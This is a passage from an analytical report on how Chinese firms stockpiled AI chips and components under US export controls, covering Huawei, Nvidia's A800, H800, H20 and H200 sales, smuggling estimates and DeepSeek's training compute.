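The decline had other causes besides the lack of processors. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, so some of the lost revenue went to Honor's new owner. US restrictions had also kept Google's apps off Huawei's new phones, which made them less attractive abroad. But its phones in China had never depended on those apps, and its total revenue fell 31% there between 2020 and 2022, compared with 22% in the rest of the world. The loss of Google's apps therefore can't explain most of the decline.

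The network business did far better. Revenue from telecoms operators fell only 6% between 2020 and 2022, while revenue from other businesses and public bodies rose 33%. But according to Bloomberg's sources, shortages of secondary components pushed Huawei towards less sophisticated Chinese parts, which could make base stations use more electricity. Huawei promised to pay operators part of the extra cost.

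The research firm TechInsights took apart a laptop that Huawei released in late 2023 and found a TSMC-made Kirin processor in a package dating from late August 2020 (*Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*). Huawei evidently still had some old chips, either held back or left over, long after there were too few to support a large phone business.

Huawei's accounts don't show its stockpile shrinking in 2021. The value of its raw materials was slightly higher at the end of the year than at the start, even though the cost of goods sold had fallen by 45%. Huawei may have replaced the scarce chips it used with parts it could still buy, or it may have been left with parts for phones it could no longer make. The total value of its parts is therefore a poor guide to whether it had the particular chips it needed.

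### Did the stockpile bridge the gap?

In August 2023, 35 months after the cut-off, Huawei released its first flagship phone with a Chinese-made processor, the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the processor using a manufacturing process about a generation behind the one TSMC had used for the Kirin 9000.

The stockpile delayed the collapse of Huawei's phone business by perhaps two quarters, and the business then lost more than half its revenue. It is therefore hard to argue that the stockpile kept the phone business going until domestic supply arrived. A half-year stock covered about a sixth of the 35-month gap. Huawei could have made its 10 million Kirin 9000s last the whole period only by selling about 3.4 million phones a year with them. Huawei reported consumer revenue of 251.5 billion yuan for 2023, little more than half the 2020 figure, although its new phone, the Mate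 60, was on sale for only the last four months of that year.

For base stations, the first reading fits much better. Huawei's revenue from telecom operators stayed close to its old level through at least 2022, more than two years after the cut-off. The 2020 stockpile may not have lasted that long, because Huawei may have found new supplies. If it did, the stockpile gave it time to find them.

The number of chips each business needed largely explains the difference. Making phones for 35 months at the 2019 rate would have taken about 700 million processors, while making base stations for the same period, at three chips each, would have taken about 3 million chips. TSMC delivered more than two-thirds of the base station chips in less than a year, but no foundry could have made 700 million phone processors on top of its regular orders. Two million Tiangang chips helped protect a business with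 about 300 billion yuan in annual revenue because each chip went into a much more expensive product.

The base-station chips may also have helped the phone business indirectly. Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021, slightly more than in 2020 although revenue fell, and 161.5 billion in 2022. By then, operators and other business customers provided about 65% of its revenue, so the businesses with better chip supplies helped pay for the search for replacements. But Huawei had 357 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2020, enough for two and a half years of research at that year's rate, so it could probably have continued much of that work even if its network business had shrunk too.

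Huawei's later spending suggests that it shifted from holding parts to securing future supply. According to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024), its advance payments to suppliers grew from 2.9 billion yuan at the end of 2019 to 52 billion at the end of 2023, while its stock of raw materials fell to 73.4 billion. The accounts don't name the suppliers, so it is unclear how much of the money went to Chinese chip makers.

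A company selling AI chips would need far fewer processors than a phone maker, but its stock would be harder to make last than a stock of base-station chips. Demand for base stations is fairly steady because it follows operators' construction plans. New AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if a chip maker's sales grew that fast, two years' stock at today's sales rate would last less than fourteen months.

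## Chinese AI companies' Nvidia purchases before the 2022 and 2023 controls

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, owned one of the country's largest collections of AI chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the fund used AI in its trading and began building computing systems from Nvidia chips in 2019. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that High-Flyer invested in 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, in 2021 and spun off its AI research as a company, DeepSeek, in May 2023.

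Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, compared High-Flyer's purchase of Nvidia chips to buying a piano, saying that the company could afford one and had people eager to play it. His account suggests that the purchase was an ordinary investment rather than one made early for fear of a ban.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes High-Flyer's cluster, which had about 1,250 servers with eight chips each. High-Flyer chose a version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot. It ran at about 83% of the speed of the A100s in Nvidia's own servers, but the whole cluster cost half as much as one built from those servers. The chips alone would have cost $100 million to $150 million at the price of $10,000 to $15,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an A100 in 2022 and 2023.

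High-Flyer's engineers had planned the cluster mainly for models far smaller than today's chatbots. After large language models arrived, the engineers added direct links between pairs of chips to move data faster. High-Flyer therefore owned chips useful for language models partly by luck. Their combined peak arithmetic performance was equal to that of about 3,200 H100s.

### A year of legal substitutes

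Nvidia kept the A800 and H800 within the October 2022 limits by giving them slower connections to neighbouring chips than the A100 and H100. Patel and colleagues report that the H800 matches the H100 in computing power. Its NVLink connection, which carries data between chips in the same server, runs at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers.

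In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024 (Reuters summary in Malay Mail, 2023). The companies wanted to stockpile because they feared new rules would ban the A800 too, according to Data Center Dynamics. They were also racing to build generative AI, so it's hard to say how much they would have ordered without that fear.

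By October, orders for 2024 alone had passed $5 billion, the Wall Street Journal reported in *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*, which World Trade Scanner republished. The August total of $5 billion also included chips due in 2023.

The ban that buyers had expected came in October 2023. On 17 October, Nvidia (2023) told investors that a new rule would also require licences for the A800 and H800. The rule gave 30 days' notice, during which Nvidia planned to deliver some of the 2024 orders early. But according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, the US government told Nvidia on 23 October that the rule applied immediately. This cut the formal notice to six days, although buyers who had taken the October 2022 rules as a sign of more to come had about a year to prepare.

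Nvidia had already delivered the 2023 orders, according to the Journal's sources, but had to cancel the 2024 orders unless it got licences. It expected little short-term harm to its business. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) reported that demand was high and that Nvidia was allocating chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere. The ban probably sent chips to other buyers without much reducing the number Nvidia sold.

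The Chinese companies had enough warning to place large orders, but there were too few chips to fill them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia hadn't given priority to making A800s and H800s in 2023 and planned to increase sales the following year. Weeks before the rule, some buyers tried to hedge by talking to Nvidia about buying more L40S chips, which are better at running AI models than at training them, but the rule covered the L40S too.

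### How much arrived

Nvidia didn't publish the number of A800s and H800s it delivered, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Its data-centre business took in about $22 billion in the four quarters to July 2023. A little over 80% of such revenue usually comes from computing hardware and the rest from networking, which puts computing sales at about $18 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips for China made up 15 to 20% of its sales while they were legal to sell there. That share of $18 billion is $2.7 billion to $3.6 billion. The number of chips this represents depends on the mix of A800s and H800s.

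| If every chip was | Assumed price | Chips delivered | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An A800 | $12,000 | 225,000 to 300,000 | 70,000 to 95,000 |
| An H800 | $30,000 | 90,000 to 120,000 | 90,000 to 120,000 |

For a given amount of spending, the mix of A800s and H800s greatly affects the number of chips but only slightly affects their total computing power, because an H800 cost about two and a half times as much as an A800 and had about three times the computing power.

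The estimate is probably low because it leaves out the last three months before the ban, when Nvidia's sales were rising fast, and includes August to October 2022, when the A800 had barely appeared. Even so, it is about three times the $1 billion that the Financial Times reported for four companies' 2023 orders. The undelivered orders for 2024 were even larger. At $30,000 each, $5 billion would have paid for about 170,000 H800s.

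Even a purchase of 120,000 H100-equivalents, which looked huge in 2023, would be only about 4% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk later estimated China had access to.

### What the buyers said about their reserves

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2023 that the company had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips because it had been the first to order H800s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’* (2023). *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic* (Ye, 2023) reported that Tencent had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations". Lau planned to keep the best chips for training and use weaker ones for inference, but he warned that the chip ban would hurt Tencent's business of renting computing power to cloud customers.

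Both predictions held up. Tencent released a new model, Hunyuan-Large, in November 2024. In May 2025, Lau said that Tencent still had enough high-end chips for "a few more generations", Tom's Hardware reported in *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. In November 2025, he said that Tencent had enough chips for its own needs but that its cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage, NetEase reported.

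The number of chips needed to train a "generation" of models can vary, though. A company can usually train another generation with the chips it has by using fewer of them for each, and Caixin Global (2025) reported that Tencent had been training its models on a smaller cluster. Tencent's 2025 stockpile may also have included H20s, which Nvidia began selling to China in February 2024. The stockpile is therefore not reliable evidence of how long the 2023 reserve lasted.

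Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2023 that the company had enough chips in reserve to keep improving its Ernie model for one or two years (Fan, 2023, *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*). He gave the same estimate on the next quarter's earnings call, according to Data Center Dynamics, so it was loose. Baidu released Ernie 4.5 in March 2025, within the two years. It was also looking for other suppliers, and had ordered 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips by November 2023, according to Reuters. Li conceded that a lack of the most advanced chips would eventually affect the pace of AI development in China.

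The clearest example of early buying was 01.AI, a start-up that the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee launched in 2023. It began amassing chips that year and borrowed from Lee's venture-capital firm to pay for them, according to The Edge Singapore's *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*. "We basically bet the farm," Lee said. Nunwick (2023) reported in *Signal* that Lee expected the chips to last around 18 months, which would have been until about May 2025.

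01.AI released a large model, Yi-Large, in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and a well-received successor, Yi-Lightning, later that year. In October 2024 Lee told TMTPost (2024) that chips and financing would not be a problem for China's leading model start-ups if they had the talent and determination. In January 2025 he confirmed that 01.AI would not train models larger than Yi-Lightning and that a joint laboratory with Alibaba would handle the very large models.

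In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, Lee gave cost as the reason for giving up the largest models, although Wallstreetcn's (2025) summary of another interview also mentions limits on chips. He told KrASIA that 01.AI trained its models on cloud services and added, "We don't own GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). He didn't say what happened to the stockpile. 01.AI may have sold the chips, or another company may have owned them all along. 01.AI gave up the largest models about four months before it had expected its chips to run out.

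### Training DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek and High-Flyer also stockpiled H800s before the October 2023 ban, according to the South China Morning Post. Patel and colleagues believe the companies had about 10,000 H800s, which would have cost $250 million to $350 million at Epoch AI's prices. Adding these to their 10,000 A100s would have raised the companies' computing power from about 3,200 to 13,200 H100-equivalents. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, such an increase would normally take about 19 months.

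DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, fourteen months after the ban. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s and reported that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, equal to about 57 days with all the chips running nonstop. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would have cost about $5.6 million.

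News reports often treated that sum as the cost of developing V3, but it covers only the official training. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that DeepSeek had said the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million. They note that a team spent several months developing one of DeepSeek's main innovations, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering.

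A stock of 10,000 H800s provides about 88 million GPU-hours a year, and DeepSeek-V3's official training used about 3% of that. The rest was available for experiments, serving users and High-Flyer's trading. A company with only 2,048 chips could have repeated the final training run, but it would have had far less computing power for the experiments needed to design it.

DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the H800's slow connections. Tensor parallelism, a common training method, has several chips share the work of each model layer and constantly exchange partial results. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek avoided this method during training and gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth. The October 2022 limits therefore required some extra engineering, but DeepSeek still had enough computing power to train a strong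 model.

The October 2023 ban had even less effect on V3, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until then and the chips kept working afterwards. A ban can take more than fourteen months to have an effect. The H800 first shipped in late 2022, so if it follows the 3.9-year median that Epoch AI found for leading chips, developers would still be publishing frontier models trained on it in 2026.

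### Failed controls or delayed ones?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 only months after o1 was announced. Some people took this as proof that export controls don't work, because a company without legal access to Nvidia's best chips had nearly caught up with the American leaders, and the restrictions had given it a reason to use its computing power more efficiently. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang had made the related point that if more investment always meant more innovation, large companies would already have monopolised it.

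Two industry leaders also played down the effect of the controls. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued that open-source design and chip packaging would let China overcome them (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "right behind us" (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Both have a commercial interest, since Huawei sells Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips and Nvidia wants to keep selling to China.

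Patel and colleagues argue that DeepSeek had such a large cluster because the controls came late. High-Flyer bought its A100s before any restrictions, and Nvidia could sell H800s to China for about a year after the first restrictions took effect. V3 is therefore good evidence that the October 2022 limits were too loose to keep Chinese companies from training strong models, but it is weak evidence about the October 2023 ban.

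Liang's remarks support the view that chips mattered. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in the 2024 interview, and named the bans on advanced chips as the problem. He estimated that China's best developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. The controls didn't cause these research shortcomings, but the shortcomings make a shortage of chips more harmful.

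DeepSeek's competitors can use the same methods, so its efficiency isn't strong evidence that chips matter less. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy its published improvements almost immediately. They also cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, matching OpenAI's GPT-4o seven months after its release should take less than half the computing power, even without an unusual breakthrough. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed GPT-4o after that same interval.

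The shortfall from a ban also starts small and compounds. Suppose a company planned to increase its computing power 2.5 times a year but received no new chips after October 2023. By December 2024 it would have about a third of the computing power it had expected, a gap that very good engineers might make up. By October 2026 it would have about a sixteenth. If the controls had completely cut off supply, their effect should have been much easier to see by then.

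No large Chinese AI company is known to have gone that long without new chips. The H20 went on sale about four months after the ban, and Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them weakened versions. The H800 reserves therefore mattered most for training, where the H20 was a poor substitute.

DeepSeek may have had other sources of chips. Patel and colleagues believe it had access to about 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia has needed a licence to sell to China since before the chip first shipped. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites leaked minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting in which Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If so, DeepSeek's later progress is partly evidence that the ban was weakly enforced, rather than that it was enforced and made no difference.

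Chinese chips had not replaced Nvidia's for training. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. In mid-2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia. A year later, according to the leaked minutes, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on them, but investors asked about that more than about any other subject.

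## The Nvidia H20 and H200 orders of 2025 and 2026

After the October 2023 ban, the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China was the H20. Its computing power was about a tenth of an H100's for training and a fifth for inference, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. In early 2025, China's largest internet companies tried to buy a year's supply of H20s before the United States could ban them too. When the US government approved sales of the much stronger H200 at the end of that year, the Chinese government told companies not to rush to buy it.

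### The rush for a million H20s

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban in 2024, according to KrASIA's sources. They later asked Nvidia to ship a total of about a million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May 2025. A Chinese executive said the industry had widely expected the ban and that "every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance".

These orders are better evidence of a pull-forward than the 2023 orders, because the buyers wanted a year's chips within months and an executive described the purchases as stockpiling. But the companies also needed more chips immediately. Demand for AI in China surged after DeepSeek's success in January, and Tencent began adding DeepSeek's model to its WeChat app in February. Nover reported in *Nvidia delays could slow down China at a crucial time* that H3C, one of China's largest server makers, had warned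 of running out of H20s. Some of the million chips would have gone straight into use even if nobody had feared a ban.

Reports differ on the size of the orders. KrASIA puts the three companies' rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Information reports at least $16 billion for the first three months of 2025, but its figure covers Chinese companies in general, with the three named as examples. Both figures can be right if other companies ordered about $4 billion worth. KrASIA's figures imply a price of about $12,000 a chip, so $16 billion would have bought roughly 1.3 million H20s. Nvidia's total sales in China over the previous year were only $17 billion.

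### How many arrived

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. The companies had prepared for months but received no formal advance notice. According to the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the new rule gave Nvidia no grace period to sell its existing inventory.

Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion from the start of its quarter on 27 January until the ban. At $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips. Even if the three companies had received all of them, they would have had less than two-fifths of what they wanted.

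According to the same report, Nvidia was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the next. Adding these to the $4.6 billion gives $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in orders reported by The Information. The totals shouldn't be expected to match exactly, because the $8 billion was a forecast and the orders began before the quarter.

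Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it couldn't sell and parts it had agreed to buy. These goods never reached a customer, so they don't count as deliveries, but they are another sign of how much Nvidia had been preparing to deliver. The charge values them at cost, not at their selling price. Excluding the charge, Nvidia's costs that quarter were about 29% of its sales. At that ratio, goods that cost $4.5 billion would have sold for nearly $16 billion. If the H20 cost half its price to make, they would have sold for $9 billion. The $10.5 billion in lost sales lies between these two estimates.

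### The time gained

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch and the ban, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. The $4.6 billion worth delivered during the rush would equal about 56,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures also imply that there were roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. If that stock had been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it was about a million in the spring of 2025.

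Adding 5.6% to a stock growing at that rate puts the buyer about three weeks ahead. This overstates the lead, because Chinese companies would have bought some H20s in those ten weeks anyway. They had bought about $13.4 billion worth in the previous year, or $2.6 billion per ten weeks. Only the remaining $2 billion looks like early buying, and it gained China about ten days. Purchases that companies brought forward in 2024 would add to this, but nobody has published a figure for them.

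If Nvidia had delivered the full $16 billion of H20s, China would have gained a little over two months. The three companies gained more than the country did, relative to the computing power they owned. If they held half of China's computing power and received all the H20s, the deliveries put them about six weeks ahead.

These results depend on counting an H20 as 15% of an H100, which is fair for training but too low for serving users. If an H20 is worth as much as an H100 for serving users, the 380,000 chips added about a fifth to China's capacity, a gain of over two months. The increase is not larger because the H20s China already had would also count for more.

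### Did the stocks last until 2026?

Shortly after the ban, Chinese technology executives said they had enough Nvidia chips to continue AI development without disruption until early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that its customers were "very calm" and still planned to build more data centres that year.

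The H20s from the rush could not have lasted until January 2026 by themselves. At the old pace of building, a million chips was a year's supply, so 380,000 would have lasted about four and a half months, until late August 2025. The companies needed about 730,000 to last until January. They may have had H20s left over from 2024, or they may have counted on chips from elsewhere.

No large Chinese company is known to have stopped developing AI models for lack of chips before 2026, so the executives were right in that sense. But Tencent said the shortage slowed its cloud business, and DeepSeek again described access to computing power as a constraint in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek has repeatedly called this its biggest constraint.

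The stocks gave companies time to try other chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were testing alternatives, including Huawei's, in the weeks after the ban. Tom's Hardware reports that moving a company's systems from Nvidia to other chips takes about three months and a lot of engineering work. Four and a half months' supply was enough to cover the move if replacement chips were available.

### What filled the gap in 2025

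Smuggled chips probably added far more computing power than the H20 rush. Epoch AI estimates that they totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). This combines an estimate based on alleged cases of missing chips, with a median of 530,000, and one based on the size of China's unofficial market, with a median of 700,000. Public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%.

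Most of these chips arrived in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 160,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, the latter more than eight times the H20 deliveries in the rush. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate for the whole period through 2025 was lower, at 452,000. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips had the power of about 44,000 H100s, not far below the 56,000 from the rush. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also describes a mismatch in trade records consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. The mismatch covers only one route into China, so the total could be higher.

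Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, or 41%, of the roughly 4 million AI cards that buyers in China received in 2025, according to the research firm IDC (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*). Huawei shipped about 812,000 and Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, 256,000. Nvidia was still the largest supplier, with 2.2 million cards, or 55%, but it has said that its share was 95% before the sanctions.

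Card counts are a poor measure of computing power, though. At $12,000 each, 2.2 million Nvidia cards would have cost $26 billion, far more than Nvidia could have earned from H20s in a year when it had to stop selling them in April. Many of the 2.2 million must have been cheaper cards or reached China in other ways. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* compares rated computing power instead and finds that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of it, but cautions that rated power may not match real performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performed about 60% as well as an H100. Even if all 812,000 Huawei cards had been 910Cs, they would have equalled fewer than 490,000 H100s.

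Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, so the H20 ban never tested a stockpile against a complete loss of supply. The undelivered H20s, worth $10.5 billion, would have added about 128,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than smugglers probably brought in that year.

### From the H20 to the H200

The US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, three months after stopping them. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese officials told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips after remarks the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made in an interview. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s, or roughly 4,000 chips at the earlier price.

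On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 as well, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, according to McGuire. On 13 January 2026, BIS said it would review each application separately, and it set conditions on security, outside testing and American supply, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

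The H200 decision shows what a stockpiler can lose when a ban is later relaxed. The three companies had been ready to spend $12 billion on a million H20s with the computing power of about 147,000 H100s. Eight months after the ban, the same money could in principle have bought 400,000 H200s, assuming a price of $30,000 each. According to the Institute for Progress, an H200 has the same processor die as an H100 but more and faster memory, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. The later purchase would have provided nearly three times as much computing power.

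But in early January, Beijing asked some Chinese companies to halt H200 orders while it decided whether to allow the chips in and on what conditions, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, which cites The Information. The government wanted to keep companies from rushing to stockpile American chips before it decided. The companies had stockpiled chips a year earlier under the threat of an American ban, and a limit set by Beijing would have given them the same incentive.

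### How many H200s reached China

By May 2026 the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, the first batches that Beijing let into mainland China. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

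By early November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 Nvidia chips each, and another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. These figures come from anonymous sources in a Reuters article that AsiaOne republished as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Intermediaries had also brought in small quantities.

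Nvidia's accounts suggest an upper limit on the number of H200s that reached mainland China through official channels. In late August the company still expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), but it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. If "several" companies means at least three, between 30,000 and 80,000 H200s had probably arrived this way.

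Nvidia's accounts fit the anonymous estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong less well, because $2.4 billion spread over that many would be only $4,000 a chip. Nvidia may not have counted most of those chips as sold, or it may have sold them to server makers elsewhere. The estimate could also be too high, though it is within what Washington might have permitted, since ten companies with an allowance of 100,000 each could buy a million.

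On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to send more. Kress gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules. The order is worth over $35 billion at list prices, more than twice the value of the H20 orders. The H20 case suggests that the cards may not all be delivered.

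| Chip and period | Ordered or permitted | Delivered to mainland China | H100-equivalents delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, 27 January to 9 April 2025 | At least $16 billion, about 1.3 million chips | About 380,000 | About 56,000 |
| H20, quarter to October 2025 | Unknown | About 4,000 | About 600 |
| H200, to November 2026 | Up to 100,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent; eight other approved buyers | 30,000 to 80,000, plus small unofficial imports | 30,000 to 80,000 |
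| RTX Pro 5500, reported October 2026 | Over 3 million | Unknown | Unknown |

The H200s that reached the mainland added 1 to 3% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, a gain of four to eleven days. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have added 21%, or two and a half months. They are a rare example of a large stock of AI chips in storage, though the companies that wanted them did not choose to store them.

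### Why a government would stop its own companies

A company with a year's supply of Nvidia chips doesn't need many Chinese ones that year. Chinese chip makers then lose sales that would pay for better designs, and customers who would find faults and adapt software to their products. The Financial Times reported that Beijing kept most of the H200s out of the mainland to support domestic chip makers.

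The work of switching to a new kind of chip makes this effect stronger. Most of it comes at the start, when a company spends about three months moving its systems, and later purchases of the same kind are easier. A company with a large stockpile can postpone that work. Waiting may be sensible for each company, even though all of them would benefit from the better Chinese chips and software that would come from switching together.

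The Chinese government also has reason to doubt that American supply will last. The United States stopped H20 sales without notice, and a stockpile only postpones the next shortage. Chips made in China are safe from a sudden American licence requirement, although the factories may still need foreign tools and materials.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, The Information reported. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, where they can more easily replace Nvidia's.

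Chinese companies' share of the domestic market has risen sharply under these limits. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. But their share can rise because Nvidia sells less, even if Chinese companies don't make more chips.

### The case against refusing chips

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China can't make enough chips to replace the ones it refuses. In December 2025 he estimated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Huawei's plans included no chip better than the H200 until late 2027.

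In his most generous scenario, Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. IDC later counted 812,000 cards, so Huawei apparently did better than most analysts had expected, although the cards may have included models weaker than the 910C he assumed. Even in his scenario, Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

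McGuire concluded that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get permission to buy better chips. The American offer of the H200 fits that explanation, but Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are harder to reconcile with it, unless Beijing was holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The official preference for Chinese chips in inference suggests that helping domestic industry was at least part of the aim.

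The policy's success depends on whether Huawei has unsold chips that Chinese companies could buy instead of H200s. McGuire says that China can't make enough 910Cs to meet demand, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory holds back output. If so, refusing 600,000 H200s leaves Chinese companies with less computing power, because Huawei can't make 600,000 more chips to replace them. The loss equals two-thirds of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates all of China's domestically made AI chips provide.

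By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase points to a shortage, and companies were evidently willing to pay far more than before for Nvidia's chips even as Chinese alternatives took most of the market.

Protected demand could still help over several years, if it persuades chip makers to build factories and customers to adapt their software. Until then, companies have to train models with fewer chips. Letting in some H200s for training reduces the harm, because Chinese chips are the poorest substitute there. But the allowance of 10,000 chips per company is small. If only one of the three companies had received its batch, that would have been about a fifth of the roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents that the three together may have gained in the H20 rush.

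## Stockpiled inputs: memory, chip dies and chip-making tools

Chinese companies have also stockpiled the parts of AI chips and the machines that make them. Parts cost far less than finished chips. In December 2024, Chinese companies bought 7 million memory stacks from Samsung, which Grunewald and Akula (2026) value at over $1 billion in *High-Bandwidth Memory*. At that price, the eight stacks in an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, cost about $1,150. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through a front company, which suggests that the chip's two dies together cost about $350. Huawei could therefore set aside the main parts of a chip for around $1,500, while Chinese internet companies paid about $12,000 for a finished H20. The H20's price also covers packaging, testing and Nvidia's profit.

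A buyer of parts can also put off deciding which chip to build, though some parts leave more choice than others. A lithography machine can print many different designs. A memory stack fits any chip that takes its type and size, but a die is already a particular processor. Stored memory can still limit which chips a company builds. Most of the Samsung memory that Huawei stored was HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, but Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs faster memory in stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. Huawei therefore had to keep making the older 910C to use up its stock.

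Parts are also useless without their complements, so the scarcest one limits how many chips the owner can finish.

### Samsung's memory

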